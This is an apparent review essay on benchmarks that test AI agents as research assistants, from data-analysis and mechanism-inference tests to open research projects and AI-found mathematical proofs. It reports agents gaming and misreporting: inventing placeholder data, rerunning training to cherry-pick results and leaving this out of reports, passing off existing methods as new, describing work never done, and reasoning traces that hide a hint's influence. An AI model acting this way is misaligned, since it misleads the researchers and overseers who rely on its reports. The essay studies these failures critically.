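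GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 13 models in August, with an average of 48% of the files in each task. Newer models have passed 50% on the leaderboard in Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), with 52.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 51.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 50.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Progress since August has been slow, as Gemini 4 Argon's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol equals less than one task out of 20.

Formatting also affected the ranking. Claude Opus 5 came seventh in August with 41%, largely because it broke the rules for output files in three tasks, in one case by renaming columns. Without those three tasks, it would have been second, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol.

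The models did much worse on large datasets, averaging 10% on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of data and 37% on those with less than 50. The gap may have more to do with managing time and disk space than with biology. Longer chains of analysis had a less clear effect. In a short summary of the study, also titled *BixBench3*, Koch (2026) reports that scores generally declined as the number of stages grew, from 30% for files made directly from the raw data to 24% for those that need three or more stages. But the paper itself gives 44% for files that need two stages, so accumulated early errors cannot fully explain the scores.

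#### Wrong settings, early exits and made-up data

To find out why runs failed, Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read a condensed record of each one and tag it with any of ten kinds of failure. Agents in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs were about twice as likely as average to stop before producing every file, or to keep repeating a command that had already failed. They were less likely than agents in other runs to use the right tool with the wrong settings, probably because an agent has to get quite far before it can make that mistake.

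Models with more tags had lower scores (rank correlation −0.92). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-5.5 had access to the grades when it assigned the tags.

Some agents also filled their files with values that did not come from the data, again more often in low-scoring runs. The tag "synthetic or placeholder output" covers both agents that invent numbers to hide a failed analysis and agents that leave an empty or dummy file where a result should be. Passing off invented numbers as results would count as fraud in a human researcher, whereas an agent that admits to a placeholder has followed the instruction to disclose skipped steps, failed commands and partial outputs in a methods report. Because the tag covers both, its frequency does not show how often agents tried to deceive.

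Invented data do little harm in BixBench3 because the program compares every file with a genuine one. But a scientist who delegates a new analysis has no genuine file to compare the results with, so a made-up table with the right columns and plausible values could easily go into the next stage unnoticed.

### Inferring a mechanism

An analysis may show that a catalyst becomes less effective over time without showing why. One possible mechanism is that molecules gradually block the surface sites where the reaction happens. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduced MechHypoBench to test whether agents can propose such mechanisms from data.

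Xie and colleagues built 300 tasks from partly real data. For each task, they took a mechanism from a published paper, turned it into equations, and applied these to the conditions recorded in an unrelated scientific dataset. The conditions keep the uneven sampling and odd groupings of real research, but the equations generate the outcomes, with some added noise. The researchers therefore know the true mechanism, and they replace the original scientific terms so that an agent can't answer by remembering the paper.

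The agent studies the data and explains in ordinary language how the outcomes arise. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then reads only this explanation and uses it to make predictions about new cases. Each case has two conditions that differ in one respect, and the model predicts whether the outcome rises, falls or stays the same between them. The score is the share of correct predictions, so two explanations that imply the same results get the same score regardless of wording.

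The main difficulty is often that an effect depends on circumstances. Suppose 80 of 100 records describe a fresh catalyst, for which a higher concentration raises the yield by 2 points. The other 20 describe a pretreated catalyst, for which it lowers the yield by 3 points. The average effect is (80 × 2 − 20 × 3)/100, or +1 point. An agent that reports only that a higher concentration raises the yield will be wrong about every pretreated catalyst. Xie and colleagues classed a task as hard if simple trends like this one gave the wrong answer in at least six of ten comparisons.

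| Explanation given to GPT-5.6 Terra | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| AI-Scientist-v2's (a research system running on GPT-5.6 Sol) | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5's | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Mechanism from a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| None | 16.7% | 16.8% |

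A correct explanation in words scores 83% on the hard tasks, so 83% is a fairer target for the agents than 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol falls well short of it. Claude Sonnet 5 scores lower on the hard tasks than a mechanism taken from a different task. This can happen because an irrelevant mechanism is wrong more or less at random, while an agent that reports the overall trend is wrong in just the cases that make a task hard. Unfinished work also lowers the scores. Agents had 30 minutes per task and produced valid answers for 214 to 289 of the 300 tasks, depending on the set-up. Each missing answer got the score for no explanation.

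A follow-up on 40 tasks suggests that part of the problem lies in the analysis. Xie and colleagues gave two of the agents summaries of how the outcome varied with the conditions. The agents could have calculated everything in these summaries from their own data, yet both scored 10 points higher with them. Telling the agents to keep a structured record of their findings raised scores by only about 2 points, presumably because a record cannot include a pattern that the agent never looked for. Even with the summaries, the agents scored lower than a written description of the true mechanism, so they also had trouble turning known patterns into an explanation.

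### Stating a claim of the right strength

If a treatment raises some measurement by an average of 2 units, with a standard error of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 4.9. These data are consistent with no effect and with an effect of 4 units, so they don't justify concluding either that the treatment works or that it has no effect.

Researchers usually use a null-hypothesis test here. The null hypothesis is normally that there is no effect, and the researcher calculates how often results at least as extreme as the observed ones would occur if it were true. In this example, they would occur about 18% of the time. That is too often to reject the null hypothesis by the usual 5% standard, but it does not show that the null hypothesis is true.

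*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, May 2026) presents a benchmark built around this idea. For each of 45 recent papers, a model receives the topic and research question, then the null hypothesis as well, and finally the experimental procedure. At each stage it predicts the paper's main finding in one sentence. The model never sees any data, so the benchmark tests forecasting more than interpretation.

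GPT-5.4 did best of the four models. It scored about 0.70 out of 1 with only the topic and question, and improved with more information. Across the models, adding the null hypothesis helped more than adding the procedure. This may be because the null hypothesis names the variables and published studies usually report an effect, so a model can do well by predicting that the null hypothesis is false. Lew and colleagues also chose the papers rather loosely. They found them by keyword, and the "mechanical materials" group includes a study of hospital patients on mechanical ventilation.

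The scoring does not measure how strong a claim is. GPT-5 judges whether the prediction and the paper agree on the direction of each effect. One paper found that treating plant fibres with a potash salt gave a plastic composite significantly better mechanical properties than the standard treatment did. GPT-5.4 predicted results "comparable to or slightly better than" the standard and received full marks. Such caution is sensible in a forecast, but under this scoring a researcher who had the data could understate or exaggerate the finding and still receive full marks.

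A second measure in MechHypoBench comes closer to testing the strength of a claim. GPT-5.6 Terra gives each possible direction a probability, and the measure averages −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct direction. Lower is better, and giving all three directions equal probability would score ln 3, or 1.10. GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations scored 0.93 on the easy tasks but 1.39 on the hard ones, and every other agent also did worse than 1.10 on the hard tasks. Predictions based on the explanations for hard tasks were therefore worse than treating all three directions as equally likely, though missing answers account for part of this. The agents did not state the probabilities themselves, so some of the overconfidence may come from GPT-5.6 Terra. But GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated probabilities poorly when Igoe and colleagues asked it for them directly.

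### When several conclusions fit the data

Competent researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football records and asked whether referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, mostly because the teams analyzed the data in different but reasonable ways. If a benchmark had used the conclusion of one of the nine as its correct answer, it would have marked the 20 teams that found an effect wrong.

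A weakness of ProjectionBench is that it treats each paper's conclusion as the truth. It doesn't penalise predictions about things the paper doesn't mention, but it deducts marks for predictions that contradict the paper, even if the paper is mistaken. Xie and colleagues object that such answer keys favour one interpretation and reward a model for having read the paper.

An answer key taken from a laboratory's records has a similar problem. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real projects and graded their proposed next steps against what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely proposed the next one the laboratory had chosen, and the best agent scored 41%. Some of the proposals marked wrong may have been sensible experiments that the laboratory happened not to choose.

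BixBench3 avoids most of these disputes by prescribing the method. Koch and colleagues explain that an agent free to choose its own method could pick a valid alternative and fail because its numbers differed from the published ones. However, this leaves out the decisions on which the football teams disagreed. The benchmark also keeps any errors in the original papers.

Simulated data allow more freedom, because the designers know the right answer whatever method the agent uses. In *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), an agent gets little guidance and possibly faulty data on a problem in genetics or medicine, and has to make a series of statistical decisions to estimate a quantity. MechHypoBench applies the same approach to explanations. In both benchmarks, the designers' assumptions determine the right answer, and those assumptions may not hold for real data.

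Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes a benchmark that uses real data and grades answers against facts that do not depend on anyone's analysis. According to Vals AI, the designers remove information such as where a sample came from, and the model has to recover it from the biological data. Up to five experts tried each problem, and problems that none of them solved are classed as "human-difficult". For some of these, the data may not contain enough information to determine the answer. The best response would then be that the question cannot be answered from the data, but grading against only the recorded fact would count that response as wrong.

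The probability measure in MechHypoBench can give some credit for that kind of honesty. An explanation that leaves two directions equally likely, one of them correct, gets a penalty of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. An explanation that favors the wrong direction and leaves a 5% chance for the right one gets a penalty of 3.0.

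## Complete research projects as tests

Most of the tests described so far cover one part of an investigation, such as choosing an experiment or interpreting a dataset. A model could be good at every part and still run a project badly, for instance by spending all its time on its first idea. Some benchmarks therefore assign a whole project and let the agent decide what to do next.

An early test of complete research projects, *DISCOVERYWORLD* (2024), is a simulated world with 120 tasks in which the agent has to form hypotheses, run experiments, analyse the results and act on its conclusions. Expert scientists found the harder tasks difficult but solvable. Agents available in 2024 failed most of the tasks or missed the explanation behind the result.

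Current agents can do well in simulated worlds. *Unsatz* (2026) tests whether agents can discover how each of 80 worlds works without an assumed form for the answer. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while none of the other seven agents solved more than 24. GPT-6 Astra solved 12 worlds that Claude Fable 5.1 did not, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 2 that GPT-6 Astra did not. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. Spending doesn't explain the lead, because the DeepSeek and Kimi agents used nearly as much of their budgets but solved about a third as many worlds.

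The designers of a simulated world know the answer because they put it there. Real research has no answer key, and benchmark designers have dealt with this by testing quite different tasks, all called research. For example, a group that forecasts floods might want to reduce its program's error on past floods, turn this year's radar data into rainfall maps by the standard method, or find out why its forecasts keep failing in one valley. A computer can measure the forecasting error in minutes and compare the maps with a correct set. The group will accept an explanation of the failures in the valley only if the evidence is convincing, because no such check exists for it.

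### Improving a measured score

*REE* (Xuan, 2026) describes the "Research Entrance Exam", a set of 100 problems from 23 scientific domains, with tasks such as reducing forecasting error. All the problems come from active research and were reviewed by specialists. The agent receives a working solution and has up to 12 hours to improve it. It can use development data while it works, but separate hidden cases determine its final score. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81. *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 67 for GLM-5.3 and 61 for Grok 4.7.

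Results from different fields come in different units, so a benchmark like this needs a common scale. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering tasks, uses a typical one:

score = (*r* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*)

Here *r* is the agent's result, *b* is the starting solution's result and *c* is an estimate of the best result attainable with current technology. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. REE measures results against the expert solution instead, which can make the same work look much better. Suppose a starting program has an error of 10, the expert solution has an error of 7, and the lowest attainable error is 1. An agent that reaches 6 has beaten the expert solution but has made only (6 − 10)/(1 − 10), or 44%, of the possible improvement. On OWE-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 41.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 41.2%. The tasks differ from REE's, but the contrast suggests that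 an agent that beats an expert solution may still have a lot of room for improvement.

The win count also doesn't show the margins. Of Claude Opus 5.5's 86 wins, 72 were by more than five points and 14 were by five points or less. Each agent tried each problem only once, and a second attempt could reverse some of the narrow results. The gap between 86 and 81 wins is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence about which of the two agents is better.

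An agent that beats an expert's published solution also might not beat an expert working on the same task. Scientists usually want a published method to work on many datasets, whereas an agent can tailor its method to the one it is given. Xuan reports that the agents' best solutions were mostly tailored in this way or combined established methods, and that both leading agents passed the expert solutions within two hours on average. A specialist given the same starting program and 12 hours might well have passed them too.

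Agents win less often when the reference solution is already tailored to the problem. FrontierCS 2, which Berkeley researchers released in December, starts from the code of 48 published computer science papers. The researchers delete the part that implements each paper's main contribution, and the agent has five hours, without internet access, to write something better. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of them, or 58%. The deleted code runs on its own paper's workloads, so it was presumably tuned for them. The subject and time limit also differ from REE's, so tailoring may explain only part of the drop from 86%.

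In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents build AI systems that compete with human-built ones. Claude Opus 5.5 does very well, and the logs give some idea why. It took measurements before designing anything and got a complete pipeline running early, starting its main training run after 44 minutes in one task. It then improved the pipeline against a quick substitute for the graded score and chose its final version by rules it had fixed in advance. These are good research habits, but most of them depend on having a number to improve.

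### Carrying out a known workflow

The 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science are closer to making the rainfall maps. They come from researchers' own work and include reconstructing images, calibrating sensors and fitting models. BixBench3, in which agents rebuild published analyses, tests the same kind of work. Somebody has already decided what the agent should produce, and a program checks the result.

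The designers chose this scope because they want agents to take over demanding, time-consuming work so that scientists can spend more time defining questions, forming hypotheses, interpreting and validating results, and communicating findings. A high score would therefore be evidence that an agent is a very useful research assistant, but weak evidence that it could take over those other parts of the job.

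In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 with 21.4%. Each model tried every task three times, or 210 runs per model, so second and third place were only two runs apart. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6%, more than double the best score from about a month earlier.

The selection of tasks probably exaggerates this progress a little. Scientists proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers rejected any that the leading systems already solved easily. As with FrontierScience, this lowered the scores of the models used in the selection more than those of later models, but it could hardly explain a rise from 30% to 65%.

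### Inventing a method

Epoch AI tested whether an agent could come up with a new idea as good as a recent human one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). With SDPO, a technique from a 2026 paper, a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and had no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

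GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for that and excluding improvements outside the scope of the task. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no improvement.

Both agents deliberately made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Training is partly random, so the best of several runs will look good even if the method does nothing. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the best of five runs will on average be 1.16σ above the true mean, and the best of ten 1.54σ above it. Claude Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report omitted its own. Both reports also presented methods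 that did little, or that already existed, as if they were useful and new.

A lack of ideas explains only part of the failure, because the agents also had trouble carrying out a known idea. When Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 the SDPO paper, it still did not match the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out during the study, and both had apparently learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original.

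This test resembles REE in that a program measures the gain. But REE counts a combination of known methods as a win, while Epoch AI was looking for something new. That difference alone doesn't explain the low scores, because GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen far short of SDPO even with full credit for borrowed ideas. The strong starting point and the slow training runs, which left room for fewer attempts, probably mattered more.

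### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that had no score to improve. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. An agent received the central question of each paper and had to write its own paper. One of the original authors then reviewed the agent's paper like a conference submission. This method, which they call a shadow evaluation, prevents the agent from looking up the answer and provides a reviewer who has already spent months on the question.

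One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for model calls and a separate GPU budget. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote finished papers. The reviewers found its first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

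The logs show that the agent gave up its best ideas too early. For the personas paper, it planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results. For the other paper, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly by testing them on small or artificial datasets. It used the remaining time, about 110 hours, to argue that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this generalization from a few failures a "proof by example".

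In earlier studies, agents kept hypotheses that the evidence had refuted, such as the isopropyl ester. Claude Opus 4.8 made the opposite mistake and dropped hypotheses after tests that were too weak to refute them. If a small experiment has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that gives up after one negative result will discard a correct hypothesis 70% of the time.

The agent also made poor use of good advice. It could ask a second copy of the model to review its drafts, and this reviewer rejected every one. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that the examples were hand-picked. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims but never started again, and it finished both projects with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

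Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether their software had caused the poor result. This agent did better in finding a realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and still contributed nothing new.

These rejections warrant caution because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The original authors had also worked for much longer than six days, and no human researcher attempted the task under the same conditions. Quite possibly, few people would have written an acceptable NeurIPS paper in that time. However, the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and an agent that leaves much of its budget unused would not necessarily do better with a larger one.

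### Follow-up papers for national laboratories

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with more questions and newer models. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and listed the conditions a publishable result would have to meet. Some follow-ups involve improving a score, but about half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The agents received the conditions in advance, along with the original paper, code and data, and had no time limit.

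Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

These standards are strict. A paper with a 95% chance of meeting each of 40 independent conditions would meet them all only 13% of the time. An agent that failed all 15 attempts could also still have a true success rate of up to about 18%. The integrity failures are harder to excuse, because describing work that never happened is a serious fault even in an otherwise excellent paper. But GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, which could explain some of its lead on integrity.

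Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. Those instructions may explain much of the difference, although a study of two papers could also have missed a problem that is common elsewhere.

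### Why agents can beat experts and still have their papers rejected

The table sets these results side by side.

| Test | Agents | Tasks | Who or what judged the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REE | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | A program, against an expert solution | Better on 86% and 81% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-6 Astra | 70 | Automatic tests | 64.6% passed |
| Epoch AI's study | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | 1 | A program, with people checking the claims | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
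| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | Authors of papers on the same questions | Both rejected |
| Lee and colleagues | Nine agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | GPT-6 Astra, using the scientists' conditions | None of 135 papers met them all |

Part of the contrast comes from comparing different models. The agents that did well on REE are newer than those in the Epoch AI study and the shadow evaluations, and results on Terminal-Bench-Science show how much can change in a month. Claude Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage in Epoch AI's test because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their study for that reason.

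Claude Opus 5.5 took both tests. It beat the expert solution on 86 of REE's 100 problems but wrote no paper that satisfied the national laboratory scientists. Newer models therefore cannot fully explain the difference in results. The tests also differ in their subjects, judges and strictness.

The most plausible remaining explanation is feedback. Suppose that each change an agent makes to a program has only a 5% chance of improving it. If the agent can measure every change and keep the good ones, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one improvement in 60 attempts (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). An agent with ordinary ideas can make a lot of progress this way, much as random mutations did in SDE's protein project. When the task is to explain something, the agent can't measure whether its new direction is better than its old one, so it has to use its own judgement. Claude Opus 4.8 made some of its worst mistakes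 in such judgements.

Scored tasks such as improving a program that reconstructs images or predicts the weather are real and valuable research, and much of applied science consists of this kind of improvement. But nobody has yet shown that an agent's REE score indicates whether it can investigate a puzzling result.

### Checking by proof

The explanation based on feedback can be tested in mathematics, where a program called a proof assistant can verify every step of a proof, even when the question is open. If agents struggle elsewhere because they lack reliable checking, they should do much better at open questions in mathematics than at those in machine learning.

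Results from 2026 fit this prediction. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes an unreleased Claude model's work on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. In August the model proved that more than 66% of them do, up from a previous best of about 42%. In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. A proof assistant checked both proofs.

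Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own experiment. They gave groups of agents a topic, access to the literature and some computing tools, and told them to make useful progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced more notes, drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they have checked.

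This is evidence that agents can do open-ended theoretical research, and it makes the two rejected NeurIPS papers look less typical. But the results don't directly contradict each other, because these agents could choose their own problems and drop any that were too hard, while Claude Opus 4.8 had to answer the question it was given. Gusev and Bernal Neira also judged the output of their own experiment, and had not yet reviewed most of it. They point out that a failure is evidence about one model on one date, whereas later models generally keep an ability that an earlier one has shown.

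### Tests in a physical laboratory

Unlike in mathematics, each result in laboratory science can take days and use up materials. REE includes no physical experiments, and Lee and colleagues chose only papers whose experiments run on a computer. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth area, but nobody has run them.

A robotic laboratory can speed up the feedback. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a fluorescent protein outside living cells. Robots prepared the mixtures and measured the yield, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the best published method. The result is striking and comes from real experiments, but GPT-5's task was again to improve a numerical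 score.

Robin, a system of several agents that FutureHouse described in 2025, came closer to an investigation. Its subject was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The project went roughly as follows:

1. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping the cells that support the retina to clear away debris more effectively.
2. It suggested existing drugs that might have this effect, as well as a way of testing them on cells.
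3. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and used the results to suggest more drugs.
4. It picked out ripasudil, an eye drug that doctors already use for glaucoma, as a promising candidate.
5. To find out how drugs of this type work, it proposed measuring which genes they affect. The results pointed to a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells.

Robin therefore formed a hypothesis, responded to results from a real laboratory and looked for a mechanism. But the project was a demonstration, not a benchmark, so it can't show how often such a system would succeed with other diseases, or how many good candidates a specialist would have found by testing the same number of drugs. The evidence for ripasudil came from cells in a dish, and many drugs that work there don't help patients.

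## Scoring the reasoning or only the result

Benchmark designers can grade an agent's result alone or also the reasoning behind it. People who rely on a scientific result face a similar choice about whether to check how it was produced. Anyone deciding whether to test ripasudil in patients needs to know how people ran Robin's cell experiments, because a list of results can't show whether the controls were adequate. A proof doesn't need this kind of check once a proof assistant has accepted it.

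### The case for each

Those who want to score the reasoning argue roughly as follows:

1. An agent can give a correct answer without having evidence for it.
2. Such an answer is luck, so the agent will probably not repeat its success on a new problem.
3. A score that counts correct answers treats lucky and well-founded ones alike.
4. So a high score gives no reason to believe the agent's next answer.

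Ríos-García and colleagues hold much the same view. They contrast current agents with DENDRAL, a program from 1965 that worked out molecular structures from mass spectra by listing candidates and eliminating those that didn't match. Anyone could inspect each of its steps. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make the more practical point that final answers reveal little about why a model fails and so are of little help in fixing it.

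The case for scoring only the result is this:

1. Scientists accept a finding because others can check it, whoever or whatever produced it.
2. A sound method need not look like a human's.
3. People who grade reasoning tend to reward what looks familiar.
4. So grading the reasoning risks penalising good work, and the result is the safer thing to grade.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) gives some support to the second premise. It points out that many people's expectations about the world come from experience rather than explicit reasoning steps, so it would be odd to demand flawless steps from a model.

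The conclusion of the first argument is too strong, because luck is unlikely to produce repeated successes. An agent with a true success rate below 86% would solve 20 out of 20 new problems less than 5% of the time. If an agent does solve all 20, there is some reason to trust its next answer, even if nobody has read its reasoning. In *Research with AI Agents* (2026), Lotz and Wenzel compare this to a laboratory analyser, which technicians validate against reference standards and then use without rechecking every reading. But they add that this works only for a fixed task, and that a research agent gets a different task with every call.

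An agent's reasoning is useful evidence about whether its success will carry over to a different task. An agent that identified 20 reaction mechanisms by comparing possible mechanisms will probably do better on an unfamiliar reaction than one that always named the most common mechanism.

The second argument depends on its first premise, and how easily others can check a finding varies a great deal between sciences.

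### Two mathematical results

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. The exponent falls slowly towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more pairs.

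In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems.

Nine mathematicians published a simplified version of the proof with their comments. One of them, Daniel Litt, writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that it did not take long to become convinced that the solution was correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in the proof assistant Lean, which is 14,831 lines long and assumes only two earlier results without proof.

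The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found in July with the help of Claude Fable, is even easier to check. The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the conjecture says, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample takes (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

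- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so the three outputs are:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The counterexample also requires a constant Jacobian determinant, and the determinant is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed both parts with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

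These results count against the first argument, at least in mathematics. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not say this had happened. A counterexample found by luck would still disprove the conjecture.

Luck does matter to anyone using the result to measure the model's ability. OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and one success does not show how often the model fails. OpenAI later reran this problem with different amounts of computing to measure the success rate. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) also reports that agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, arrived at the same central approach after 15 rounds of exploration. Both make a single lucky run a less plausible explanation.

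A correct result can also leave people without an explanation. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao notes that about 1,300 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant. The map's three polynomials have at most 360 coefficients between them, so this looks like a miracle. Tao's later explanation is that a cubic polynomial with three different roots can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. The map essentially multiplies the two factors, so three starting points can give the same product. One step still lacks a fully satisfying geometric reason.

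To test understanding, a benchmark could require such an explanation and grade it as a further result. MechHypoBench does this. An explanation can be good even if it doesn't describe how the model found the answer.

### What experiments require

The strength of an experimental claim depends partly on how researchers gathered the evidence. Suppose a treatment has no effect and a researcher compares it with a control on 20 independent outcomes, using the usual 5% standard. The chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A report that mentions only the significant outcome looks the same as a report of a single planned test. The reader needs to know how many comparisons the researcher made, which data they left out and why they stopped.

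These are facts about what the researcher did, not what they were thinking. For an agent, most of them are in the software's log of tool calls and results. In Epoch AI's study, the agents played down or omitted from their final reports the repeated training runs that had made their results look better. A grader assessing an experiment should therefore start with the log and treat the agent's commentary as weaker evidence.

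How much the log matters depends on how cheaply someone else can test the claim:

- For a proof, the result is enough.
- For a forecasting program, a grader can measure the error on hidden cases, so the result is again nearly enough.
- For a laboratory finding, replication is possible but may take months, and until then confidence has to rest on the record of the experiment.
- For an event that nobody can repeat, such as a particular epidemic, the record carries almost all the weight.

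Lotz and Wenzel warn that agents' traces are usually too long for people to review. Benchmark designers therefore tend to have an LLM judge review them, which helps only if the trace is accurate and the judge is sound.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. A common test adds a hint, such as "the answer is C", and checks whether the trace mentions using the hint when the model follows it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In one case, a model given a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4 wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from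 the hint.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can overstate the problem. Results also depend on which text the grader reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 openly available reasoning models. In 55.4% of these, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it did so in neither. A grader who read only the answers would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the cases.

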